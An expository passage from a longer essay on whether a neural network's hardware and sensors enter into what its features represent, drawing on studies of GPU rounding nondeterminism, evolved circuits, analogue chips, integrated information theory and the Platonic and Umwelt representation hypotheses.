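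The content could then be centred, as in "my lens is scratched", and the robot wouldn't need a description that distinguishes its camera from others. But the state of its camera would need to vary. If the camera never changed, the uncertainty $H(Z)$ about its state $Z$ would be zero. The information $I(Z; h)$ that the robot's activity $h$ carries about that state can't exceed $H(Z)$, so it would be zero too. The camera would still affect every feature, but no feature would carry information about it. CLIP's output carries information about cameras only because its pictures came from many of them. For a robot with one camera, that information has to come from changes such as scratches, dirt, zooming and wear.

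## Whether the computing hardware enters into the content

Unlike a scratch on the lens, the chip that runs a robot's network seems to leave no mark on the network's activity.

### The argument from identical arithmetic

The argument is that a feature carries information about something only if its activity varies with that thing, and that a digital computation gives the same values on every device that performs the same arithmetic correctly. A network's features therefore carry no information about the device, and by Harding's first requirement they can't represent it.

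As with any other property, the features carry no more information about the device than the sensor's reading does. Such information can enter the input by accident, as when a phone model always pairs a certain chip with a certain camera, so that the marks the camera leaves in a picture also indicate the chip. It can also be supplied on purpose, when someone tells the system about its chip or connects a thermometer to it.

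The hardware also doesn't seem to fix a feature's content. If two devices compute the same function, a feature responds to the same inputs on both, and later layers use it in the same way. Neither Neander's theory nor Millikan's would then give a reason to assign it different contents on the two devices.

The argument leaves out speed. Suppose a robot learned, using a chip that takes a tenth of a second to turn an image into a command, to catch rolling balls. A ball moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres in that time, so the network would learn to aim 20 centimetres ahead. On a chip twice as fast, the ball would travel only 10 centimetres, and the arm would reach too far even though every number in the network was the same. The slow chip shaped the network and arguably helped determine how far ahead a feature represents the ball as being, but the feature is still about the ball.

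### Rounding

The second premise depends on what counts as the same arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240. GPUs, the graphics processors that run most language models, split long sums among many small processors, and different GPUs may split them differently.

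Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs at a time and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The models always chose the most probable next token, so their answers should have been the same every time. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one model gave differing answers across the twelve arrangements to more than 90% of a set of maths problems. In a 32-bit format, it did so for only 2.2%. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format.

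Differences this large come from near ties between possible next words. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it output "have" instead. Each new token becomes part of the model's input, so after the first difference the model is continuing a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) therefore counts only the first difference between two answers. After that point, most of the difference in activity comes from the input, not directly from the chip.

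Much of the variation is unrelated to which chip is in use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a GPU gives exactly the same result each time it repeats the same multiplication. Yet 1,000 identical requests to one model, again with the most probable token chosen each time, produced 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, and then 992 of the answers placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the batch size varied with the number of other requests arriving at the same time, which changed the order of the additions. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

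The type of GPU can change a model's output even when the batch size has no effect. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) sent the same requests to one small model on two GPUs, using software whose results don't depend on the batch size. The output tokens differed in about 58% of the requests, though accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. The choice of software can affect accuracy more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), six programs for running models on the same type of GPU gave accuracies up to 11 percentage points apart for one model and 17 for another.

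These differences are also detectable in a model's output. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, trained a classifier on the exact digits of a language model's output scores. It picked the right combination of GPU, number format and software from 18 options 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no mistakes on the combinations that used BF16 and was right about two thirds of the time on those that used a more precise 16-bit format.

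But Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti using image classifiers, because the two GPUs do the calculations identically. This is as expected from the argument. The two GPUs are like metamers, except that what matches is their arithmetic rather than a sensor's response. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) also lists several different GPUs with the same numerical fingerprint, and one GPU, the RTX 4000 Ada, with two fingerprints, depending on the software version. The trace therefore indicates a way of doing arithmetic, which is only loosely connected to a particular device.

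Such a trace doesn't make the hardware part of the content, for the same reason that CLIP's trace of a camera doesn't make the camera part of it. The later layers don't use the last digits as information about the chip, and if those digits cause a wrong answer about Feynman, the model is wrong about Feynman, not the chip. This would change if the trace had a consumer that used it to identify the device, such as a program that ran a model only if the device's fingerprint matched the one its owner had registered. The fingerprint could then misidentify the device. For example, an RTX A4000 would pass as an RTX 4000 Ada under the software version that gives both the same fingerprint. But that content would belong to a security check that someone designed, not to a feature the model learned.

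Rounding can also shape what a model learns. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by rewarding correct answers, using one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. The two programs rounded differently, and without a correction for the difference, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. When the researchers made the two programs agree to the last digit, training remained stable.

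### A network that computed with rounding errors

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that depended on rounding to work. Its layers only multiplied and added. Stacking such layers should add nothing, because a single such layer can always compute whatever several can. Ordinary networks avoid this by putting a nonlinear step between layers.

In the 32-bit format the network used, the smallest ordinary positive number, $\mu$, is $2^{-126}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Some hardware can represent still smaller numbers, but the software turned this off for most operations, so in those operations anything smaller became zero. A value of $0.6\mu$ becomes 0, but if the input doubles, the value is $1.2\mu$ and is kept. A linear calculation can't do this, since doubling its input has to double its output.

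To use this, the researchers scaled the network's activity down to around $\mu$. Ordinary training uses calculus to work out how each weight affects the result and ignores rounding, so they used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that work better. The network then correctly identified 96.7% of handwritten digits on a standard test, compared with 92% after ordinary training.

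This is strong evidence of shaping, because the network couldn't have learned these features with exact arithmetic. It is also a case of fixing, because the same weights would compute something almost linear on a machine that kept the smaller numbers, and a feature that had responded to a certain kind of pen stroke would presumably respond to something else. The cut-off at $\mu$ helps determine what the feature represents, as the marks on a thermometer help determine what a reading means. But the feature is about pen strokes and carries no information about the cut-off, because the cut-off never varies while the network runs.

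The example is consistent with the argument from identical arithmetic, but it shows that "the same arithmetic" has to include the same format and setting. Any machine that matched on both would give the same results.

### Thompson's circuit

A circuit that Adrian Thompson presented in 1996 is a more serious exception, because it didn't work digitally. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes how he used a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. He wanted the circuit to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells and no clock. This is difficult because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

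Thompson used a genetic algorithm to find the wiring. It started with 50 random configurations, tested each one on the real chip, and bred new configurations from the more successful ones, with occasional mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit told the tones apart without visible errors. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse without them. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. A diagram of the circuit's logic would omit those effects.

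Thompson tested how much the circuit depended on its hardware by moving the configurations to another region of the same chip. The best one performed about 7% worse there. Another member of the same population came within 0.1% of perfect performance, and after 100 more generations evolution had produced a perfect circuit for the new region. Many retellings claim that the circuit worked on only one chip. Thompson expected something like this, but he did not test the circuit on other chips.

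The silicon clearly shaped this circuit. It also helped set the boundary between "low" and "high", which lay somewhere between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz and shifted with temperature. The chip was at about 31 °C during evolution. At 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped briefly to the voltage for 1 kHz.

Someone who knew which tone was playing could therefore have inferred from the output that the chip was hot. Unlike a digital network's activity, the output carried information about the circuit's own hardware. But nothing used the output to detect heat. The output's function was to identify tones, so the drops are best understood as errors about the tone.

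### Analogue chips and mortal computation

Engineers also build analogue chips for neural networks, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Small differences in manufacturing make each connection on such a chip a little stronger or weaker than intended. In *Pattern representation and recognition with accelerated analog neuromorphic systems* (2017), a network's accuracy fell from 97% in software to 72% when the researchers transferred its weights to an analogue chip.

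They then continued training with the chip in the loop. The chip ran the network, while an ordinary computer calculated corrections to the weights as if the chip were perfect. These corrections were only approximate, but accuracy returned to 95% after 40 rounds. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes this method on an analogue system called BrainScaleS and reports repeated training runs with different sets of the system's artificial neurons.

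Training on the chip isn't always best. *Advancing Memristive Analog Neuromorphic Networks* (2016) describes an alternative in which a computer calculates the weights for a specific chip from its known defects. In a test with three classes of pattern, methods that calculated the weights on a computer reached 100%, while training on the chip alone reached about 70%.

Suppose a network needs a connection of strength 0.60, but on chip A that connection delivers only 80% of its setting. Training will raise the setting to 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If someone copies the setting to chip B, where the same connection delivers 110% of its setting, the connection's strength will be about 0.83.

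The setting of 0.75 doesn't seem to represent the defect in chip A. A perfect chip whose network needed a strength of 0.75 would have the same setting, so a defect can't be inferred from the number alone. Nor does anything in the network use the setting to keep track of defects. Kotani and Ng's model of colour vision, by contrast, used its entries for the cones to interpret their signals. A chip that stored an estimate of 80% for the weak connection, and used it to correct the signal, would be a good candidate for a case where the hardware enters into the content.

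Compensation also makes the network's activity less dependent on the chip. If the compensation is perfect, the activity on chip A is the same as on a chip without defects. The information about the defects is then in the weights, but not in the features.

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term *mortal computation* in 2022 for cases like this. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his explanation that the learned weights are "only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation dies with the hardware. The weights of an ordinary digital network are immortal in this sense, because any suitable computer can run a copy. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that a mortal system's knowledge and quirks are lost when its hardware fails.

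That is true if nobody has passed the knowledge on. Hinton suggested doing this by distillation, which trains a second device to give the same outputs as the first. The second device ends up with different weights that suit its own defects. The setting of 0.75 can't be copied directly, but the content of a feature can still be shared, just as two people with differently wired brains can think about the same cup. However, distillation only makes the outputs match, so the second device may produce them using different features. To copy the content of a particular feature, an engineer would also have to check that the new device had a feature that responded to the same things and had the same role.

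Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation, which differ on whether a direct copy is possible even in principle. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that outside programmers don't fully know. Someone who measured every connection on chip A could then calculate the right settings for chip B, and would set the connection there to about 0.55. On the second, the hardware does something no ordinary computation does, so those measurements wouldn't be enough. The analogue chips described here give no reason to go beyond the first reading, since the networks on them began as ordinary software.

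### Being told about the hardware, sensing it, and introspection

A digital network can still get information about its hardware from its input, for example through language. If an operator tells a language model that it is running on an H100, a type of Nvidia GPU, the model can answer questions about the chip's memory or write code that suits the chip. The model then represents the chip by description, much as a person can learn from a book how many neurons a human brain has.

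This meets all of Harding's requirements. The statement carries information as long as operators usually tell the truth, and the model uses it. It can also be false. If an operator moves the model to an A100 without changing the instructions, the model misrepresents its chip. Zhang and colleagues developed their method partly because some companies may run models on cheaper hardware than they advertise. A model can also learn such descriptions from its training text, but text written before its release can at best describe the hardware its developers planned to use.

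A model represents its own hardware only if it uses the information as information about itself, for example by declining a task that would need more memory than it has. An active feature for the H100 isn't enough, since the same feature can be active while the model summarises an article about somebody else's data centre.

The other way hardware can enter the content is through a sensor. Suppose an engineer adds the temperature of a robot's processor to the controller's inputs, and the controller learns in training to simplify its plans when the processor is close to overheating. A feature that caused this change could represent that the processor is too hot, which is the kind of content Akins called narcissistic. If a faulty thermometer activated the feature while the processor was cool, that content would be false. Thompson's circuit was also sensitive to temperature, but nothing in it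 used this sensitivity to manage the heat.

A language model might also report on its own internal activity. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by recording the activity typical of a concept, adding it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. This suggests that the model's reports can depend on the activity itself, though the ability is limited and unreliable.

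Even a perfect ability of this kind would give the model no access to its chip. Lindsey changed a list of numbers in one of the model's layers, and the same list would produce the same report on any device that does the same arithmetic. The report is about the vehicle, described as a pattern of activity, not about the transistors in which that pattern occurs.

### Integrated information theory

Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, apply *integrated information theory* (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. They argue that the meaning of an experience lies entirely in how the parts of a physical system affect one another. On this view, a stimulus only triggers a meaning, and a dream can have the same meaning without any stimulus. IIT thus rejects the assumption made so far in this report, that a feature's content depends on what it responds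 to and what uses it.

The formalism treats a system as a set of units that are either on or off. It requires the probability of each next state when someone sets the units to a given current state. The calculation then has three stages.

1. Divide a candidate set of units into parts and measure how much of its causal power over itself is lost. Use the division that makes the least difference. The set with the largest loss is called a *complex*, and according to IIT it is what has the experience.
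2. For each group of units within the complex, find the states of other units in the complex that it most specifically links as cause and effect. Each such link is a *distinction*, and distinctions that overlap on the same units are bound by *relations*. Together they form the *cause-effect structure*, which IIT identifies with the experience and its meaning.
3. Work out how far a stimulus brought about the current state.

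For the last stage, let $m$ be the state of a group of units and $x$ the stimulus. Let $p$ be the probability of $m$ given $x$, and $q$ the average probability of $m$ if all possible stimuli are equally likely. When $p$ is at least $q$, the *triggering coefficient* is

$$t(x, m) = \frac{\log_2(p/q)}{\log_2(1/q)}$$

and otherwise it is zero. If a unit is on for a quarter of all stimuli and a certain stimulus always turns it on, then $q = 1/4$, $p = 1$ and $t = 1$. If the stimulus turns it on only half the time, $t = 1/2$. The coefficient measures how much the stimulus contributed to the state. It doesn't determine what the state means, which depends on the second stage.

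Mayner and colleagues use "perceptual structure" for the part of the structure that a stimulus triggers. They combine the perceptual structures triggered by a series of stimuli typical of an environment, and measure how rich and varied the result is. In a system that evolution or learning has adapted to its environment, they expect this measure to reflect *matching*, a correspondence between the system's meanings and the causes at work around it. They use matching to explain how a meaning intrinsic to the system can still concern things outside it.

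In a computer, IIT's units have to be physical. A chip with one physical part for each artificial neuron, wired like the network, would have a very different structure from a conventional processor that calculated the neurons one after another, even if both ran the same network and gave the same outputs. In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues argued for this conclusion by analysing a simple computer that simulates a small network of logic gates. According to IIT, the same program can therefore have different meanings on different devices, or no unified meaning at all. The material itself doesn't matter, since two devices with the same causal organisation would have the same meaning.

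This view depends on several commitments that one can reasonably reject. IIT starts from the assumption that every conceivable experience has five properties, such as being unified and definite. Critics doubt that all five are beyond question. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that a physical system must have the mathematical properties that IIT pairs with them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that, under IIT, a large but simple grid of logic gates that does nothing intelligent would be more conscious than a person. Tononi accepted that a suitable grid would be conscious. He replied that intuitions about grids are no evidence against a theory that explains facts about the brain. But anyone less convinced by the theory will take the grid as a reason to doubt it.

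In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the *unfolding argument*, which challenges whether IIT can be tested. In a recurrent network, activity can flow back to earlier units. For any limited period, a network without such loops can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but IIT assigns it no consciousness. The two networks would give identical reports about their experiences, so no experiment that relies on reports could show that IIT is right about the difference. Defenders of IIT answer that researchers can test the theory on human brains, where there are other reasons to trust people's reports, and then extend it to other systems. But behaviour can't be used to check the extension to computers.

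The full calculation is also infeasible for a modern chip, because a complex of $n$ units has $2^n - 1$ groups to examine, which is already more than a million for 20 units. Mayner and colleagues illustrate their formalism with simple models.

IIT's "meaning" also differs somewhat from what Harding or Millikan mean by content. Suppose two computers with different designs run the same program and sort the same tomatoes into the same crates. If both put a blue bottle cap in a crate, both make the same mistake, which one can explain without mentioning their causal structures. A difference in meaning between the computers would explain nothing about the sorting. And since a cause-effect structure is the same whether a tomato, a bottle cap or a dream brought it about, it isn't correct or incorrect by itself. To say that a computer has mistaken a cap for a tomato, a proponent of IIT would need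 to use the matching between structures and environments, which again depends on what is outside the chip.

Integrated information theory (IIT) might still be right about experience. If so, the hardware would determine what, if anything, it is like to be a system, but an experience of a triangle would not be an experience of transistors. The hardware would be closer to fixing the content of the experience than to being included in it.

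## Whether systems with different sensors learn the same features

A network learns the same features on any two computers that do the same arithmetic. Changing the sensor matters more because it changes the network's input. But a network that takes in colour images, one that takes in infrared images and one that takes in only text all get their input from the same world, and with enough training they might learn much the same features. If so, the choice of sensor would affect a network's features less as networks improved.

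### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows cast by events in the world.

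Convergence here doesn't mean that two networks have the same weights, or that a certain unit does the same job in both. Huh and colleagues describe a network by how similar its activity is for any two inputs. If $f(x)$ is the network's activity on input $x$, the similarity of two inputs is

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

which means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Two networks are *aligned* to the extent that their similarities agree, and they converge if they become more aligned as they get larger and better. Rotating all of a network's activity changes the numbers but not $K$, so it makes no difference to alignment. To compare an image network with a language model, researchers use pairs of inputs, such as photographs and their captions.

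The measure they rely on most looks only at nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ items, one finds the $k$ most similar other items in each network, $N_1(i)$ and $N_2(i)$, and works out what share of them are the same:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_1(i) \cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with three items.

| Pair | Similarity in an image network | Similarity in a language model |
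|---|---|---|
| Lemon and tennis ball | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Lemon and banana | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Tennis ball and banana | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With $k = 1$, the lemon scores 0 because its nearest neighbour is the tennis ball in the image network and the banana in the language model. The banana and the tennis ball each score 1 because the lemon is their nearest neighbour in both networks, even though the language model's similarity between the tennis ball and the lemon is only 0.2. The average is 0.67, not far above the 0.5 expected from random choices between the two possible neighbours. With $k = 2$, any two networks would score 1.

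Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared image networks with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours (the items it represented most similarly) overlapped with those of the image networks. The highest overlap score was about 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment or large unexplained differences.

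They also have a mathematical argument for convergence, set in an idealised world of separate events. Each sensor records every event in a one-to-one way, and a network learns to tell whether two readings came from events close together in time. For a family of networks trained like this, the best solution is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two readings occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is $\log 4 + c$. One-to-one sensors are recodings of one another. They change how events are written down but not how often the events occur, so a network behind any of them should learn the same similarities.

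The argument fails for real sensors because they have metamers. In an earlier example, ripe and unripe fruit gave the same reading on sensor A and different readings on sensor B. Suppose the two kinds of fruit are equally common, and that monkeys turn up near ripe fruit four times as often as by chance but near unripe fruit only as often as by chance. Leaving out the constant, a model with sensor B learns a similarity of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, between monkeys and ripe fruit, and 0 between monkeys and unripe fruit. A model with sensor A gets the same reading for all the fruit, and monkeys turn up near it 2.5 times as often as by chance, so the model learns a similarity of about 0.92. More training wouldn't make the two models' similarities match.

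Huh and colleagues accept this limit, and note that touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not the colours. They suggest that the information two networks' inputs share, and the capacity of each network, limit how closely the networks can align. In a preliminary test, language models aligned better with image networks when the captions were more detailed, as one would expect if short captions had left out information.

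### Measuring the similarity again

Two later studies question how much convergence there was to explain. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures give a positive score even to networks that have nothing in common. One is CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the similarities of all pairs of items instead of only the nearest neighbours. Two networks whose activations are unrelated random numbers still get a CKA score above zero, and the score rises with the number of units per layer. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, this means reporting the highest of 768 scores.

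To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that captions no longer went with their own pictures, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and counted only the part of the real score above the level $\tau$ that about 95% of the shuffled scores stayed below:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

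If $\tau$ is 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. The correlation between the CKA score and how good the language model was fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. These figures measure how closely alignment follows ability, not how aligned the networks are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks improve, their representations become more similar in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

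Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the nearest neighbours match in much detail. The original test used 1,024 pairs and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, roughly 1% of the collection. If a collection that small has only two pictures of cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the image network's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car.

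Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between an image network and a language model fell as the collection grew. Measured over each item's ten nearest neighbours, it fell from 0.135 on the small collection to 0.008 on one of 15 million items. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so larger collections don't lower every score this much. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement between images and text held steady as the collection grew. The two kinds of network therefore agree about broad categories, but seldom about which particular items are most alike.

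Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend reported in 2024 had continued. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, alignment with image networks levelled off, and the recent models fell short of the trend. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by measures closer to plain text prediction.

Short captions don't fully explain the gap. Agreement rose as the captions got longer, but leveled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that correlates the distances between all pairs of items, images and text reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image networks. The figure rose to between 77% and 85% for pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Koepke and colleagues' claim that images and text share coarse structure but differ in fine structure may therefore be too simple.

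Networks can be similar before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks can resemble each other only because they have similar designs and receive the same text in similar forms, or because of the chance similarity that Gröger's correction removes. So we can't assume that similarity between trained networks with the same kind of sensor comes from learning about the world.

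### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Telescopes allow a cleaner comparison than photographs and captions, which differ in more than the sensor because a caption contains only what somebody chose to write. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested 36 trained networks on observations of the same galaxies by different instruments. In most of the comparisons, the same network received images of each galaxy from two telescopes that differed in resolution, sensitivity and the wavelengths they recorded. In all 139 comparisons, the galaxies' neighbours in at least one layer agreed more than chance would explain.

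They then tested whether a readout fitted to one telescope's images would work on the other's. For redshift, which is how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards longer wavelengths, a linear readout had an average $R^2$ of 0.503 on new images from the same telescope. On images from the other telescope, the $R^2$ was negative for all 31 pairs they tested, with a median of −1.43. A negative $R^2$ means guessing the average redshift every time would have been more accurate.

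A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that with the first telescope, the activity along some direction is 1, 2 and 3 for three galaxies with redshifts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A readout that divides the activity by 10 then gives the correct redshifts. If the second telescope's images raise the activity to 4, 5 and 6, the differences in activity between the galaxies stay the same, but the readout now gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and its $R^2$ is −12.5. Refitting the readout on a few galaxies with known redshifts would correct the error here, but Duraphe and colleagues deliberately allowed no refitting.

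*The Platonic Universe* (2025), an earlier study of networks and telescopes, points out that astronomers reconcile different instruments' records of the same galaxies into a single physical account. They must calibrate the instruments to do this. The networks' activity also needed calibration, as a thermometer's column does. The experiment provides less evidence about what networks would learn if trained on data from different telescopes, because the image comparisons used the same network for both telescopes.

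### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers, which people can't see, but not red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that what a system represents depends on the constraints under which it develops. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a neural network's include its design, training data and objective. On this view, two systems develop similar features where their constraints overlap, and systems need not all be approaching a single best set of features.

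The Umwelt hypothesis allows for some features that nearly every system shares. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation carry very different information, but all of them can indicate that something solid is in the way. The hypothesis differs from the Platonic hypothesis in how it explains the remaining differences between systems. Bosch and colleagues take the Platonic hypothesis to mean that these differences are errors or signs of incomplete learning, so they should follow no pattern and should shrink as systems improve. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, many of the differences suit the needs of the system that has them, and those should persist.

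As evidence, Bosch and colleagues point to animals such as the mantis shrimp, which has sixteen types of photoreceptor, and migrating birds that can sense the earth's magnetic field. These differences clearly aren't noise. But they don't count against the hypothesis as Huh and colleagues qualified it, since a bird with a magnetic sense gets information that a person doesn't. The two hypotheses come apart only in some cases:

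| What differs between two networks | Platonic hypothesis, as qualified | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting weights | Differences shrink as the networks improve | Any differences are small or follow no pattern |
| Which stimuli the sensors can tell apart | Differences remain | Differences remain |
| Tasks, with equally informative sensors | Differences shrink as each network learns more tasks | Differences remain and follow the tasks |

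The first row doesn't clearly support Bosch and colleagues, although they count differences between networks with different random starting weights among the evidence for their view. Random weights aren't adapted to anything, so those differences look more like the noise that the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

The last row could give a decisive result, but it is hard to use. Huh and colleagues claim convergence only for systems that are good at many tasks, and say that special-purpose systems may not converge. But two networks that each learn a great many tasks will largely share those tasks, so the Umwelt hypothesis also predicts that they will become alike. The list of constraints is also so long that one can nearly always find an overlap after the fact. To make a real prediction, a supporter of the hypothesis has to say beforehand which constraints matter.

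Existing networks are poorly suited to testing the two hypotheses. Bosch and colleagues point out that most image networks train on pictures people took of places where people live, with categories people named, and that many have designs inspired by human vision. Either hypothesis would predict that such networks learn similar features. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks with much less in common, such as ones trained on smells or echolocation.

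### Stimuli that match for a whole network

A network produces the same features for many stimuli that its sensor distinguishes, so it has metamers beyond those of its sensor. These are stimuli for which $f(S(x_1)) = f(S(x_2))$ even though $S(x_1)$ and $S(x_2)$ differ. *MAME* describes a method for finding them that uses human judgments.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for vision and hearing networks. These are artificial pictures or sounds adjusted until they produce nearly the same activity as a natural one at a chosen stage of the network. When the researchers matched activity at a late stage, people often couldn't recognise the metamers. Other networks often failed too, and the metamers they recognised best were generally the ones people recognised best.

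The image networks all took in ordinary digital pictures, so a difference in sensors can't explain why they disagreed. They also didn't need to merge these particular stimuli to recognise objects, because other networks did the same task without merging them. Much of the difference therefore seems specific to each network, which fits the Platonic account better than the Umwelt one. The difference may still not disappear as networks improve.

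Networks can be perfectly aligned on natural pictures and still have different metamers. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every natural picture. One network has a feature whose activity is twice the brightness of the first pixel, and another has a feature whose activity is the sum of both brightnesses. The two activities are equal for every natural picture. For example, both are 4 when the brightnesses are (2, 2). But for an artificial picture with brightnesses (3, 1), the first feature has an activity of 6 and the second has an activity of 4. The artificial picture and the (2, 2) picture are therefore metamers for the second feature only, and no comparison of the networks on natural pictures could reveal this difference.

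### Colour categories

People divide the continuous range of hues into a few categories, such as green and blue. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), Jelmer de Vries and colleagues looked for similar categories in a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Without changing the rest of the network, they trained new output layers to sort a few selected colours, then tested them on the colours in between. The borders between categories stayed largely in place when the selected colours changed, and they agreed quite well with the borders that people drew in a similar experiment. If the network had treated hue as an even continuum, the borders should have fallen about halfway between the selected colours and moved with them.

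Arash Akbarinia's *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (2025) used a different test, in which a network or a person picks the odd one out of several colours. Networks trained only on images predicted about 80% of the human results, and networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, accounted for the rest. Akbarinia also examined 24 networks, each trained on a different visual task. Human-like colour categories appeared mainly in networks trained to recognise things or work out their three-dimensional layout, and not in those trained on simpler image processing.

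Networks with no human eyes or upbringing also arrive at human colour categories, but this doesn't show that the categories reflect how colours are distributed in the world. The photographs came from cameras whose three kinds of photosite roughly imitate the three receptors of the human eye, so that pictures look right to people, and the object labels also came from people. Two lights that look the same to people will usually look much the same in an ordinary photograph, and a network trained on such photographs could not learn to put them in different categories.

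The same problem affects a colour study by Huh and colleagues. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur together in photographs, and compared this with arrangements from language models. Both resembled a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. They take this as a sign that models learn similar representations from images and text. But both arrangements may reflect human colour vision, since the photographs came from cameras made for human eyes and the text came from people's descriptions of what they saw.

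A better experiment would record the same scenes with an ordinary camera and with one that had four kinds of photosite, as a pigeon's eye has four kinds of cone, and then train networks on each set of images with the same tasks. If the borders between colours changed with the camera, the sensor would be responsible for them. Akbarinia's result suggests also varying the tasks.

### Words for what people see and do

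Language models offer a more extreme comparison, because a model trained only on text gets no input from a camera or a limb. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings on many scales, including how pleasant the thing is, how strongly one experiences it by sight or smell, and how much one uses the hands or feet in dealing with it. The models agreed with people most on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less on the sensory scales, and least on the movement scales.

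Models that had also trained on images agreed better with people on scales related to vision than text-only models did. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on images. Still, if the models trained on images did better only because they were better models in general, there would be no particular reason for the improvement to show up in vision. In their commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn through their senses from what they learn through language.

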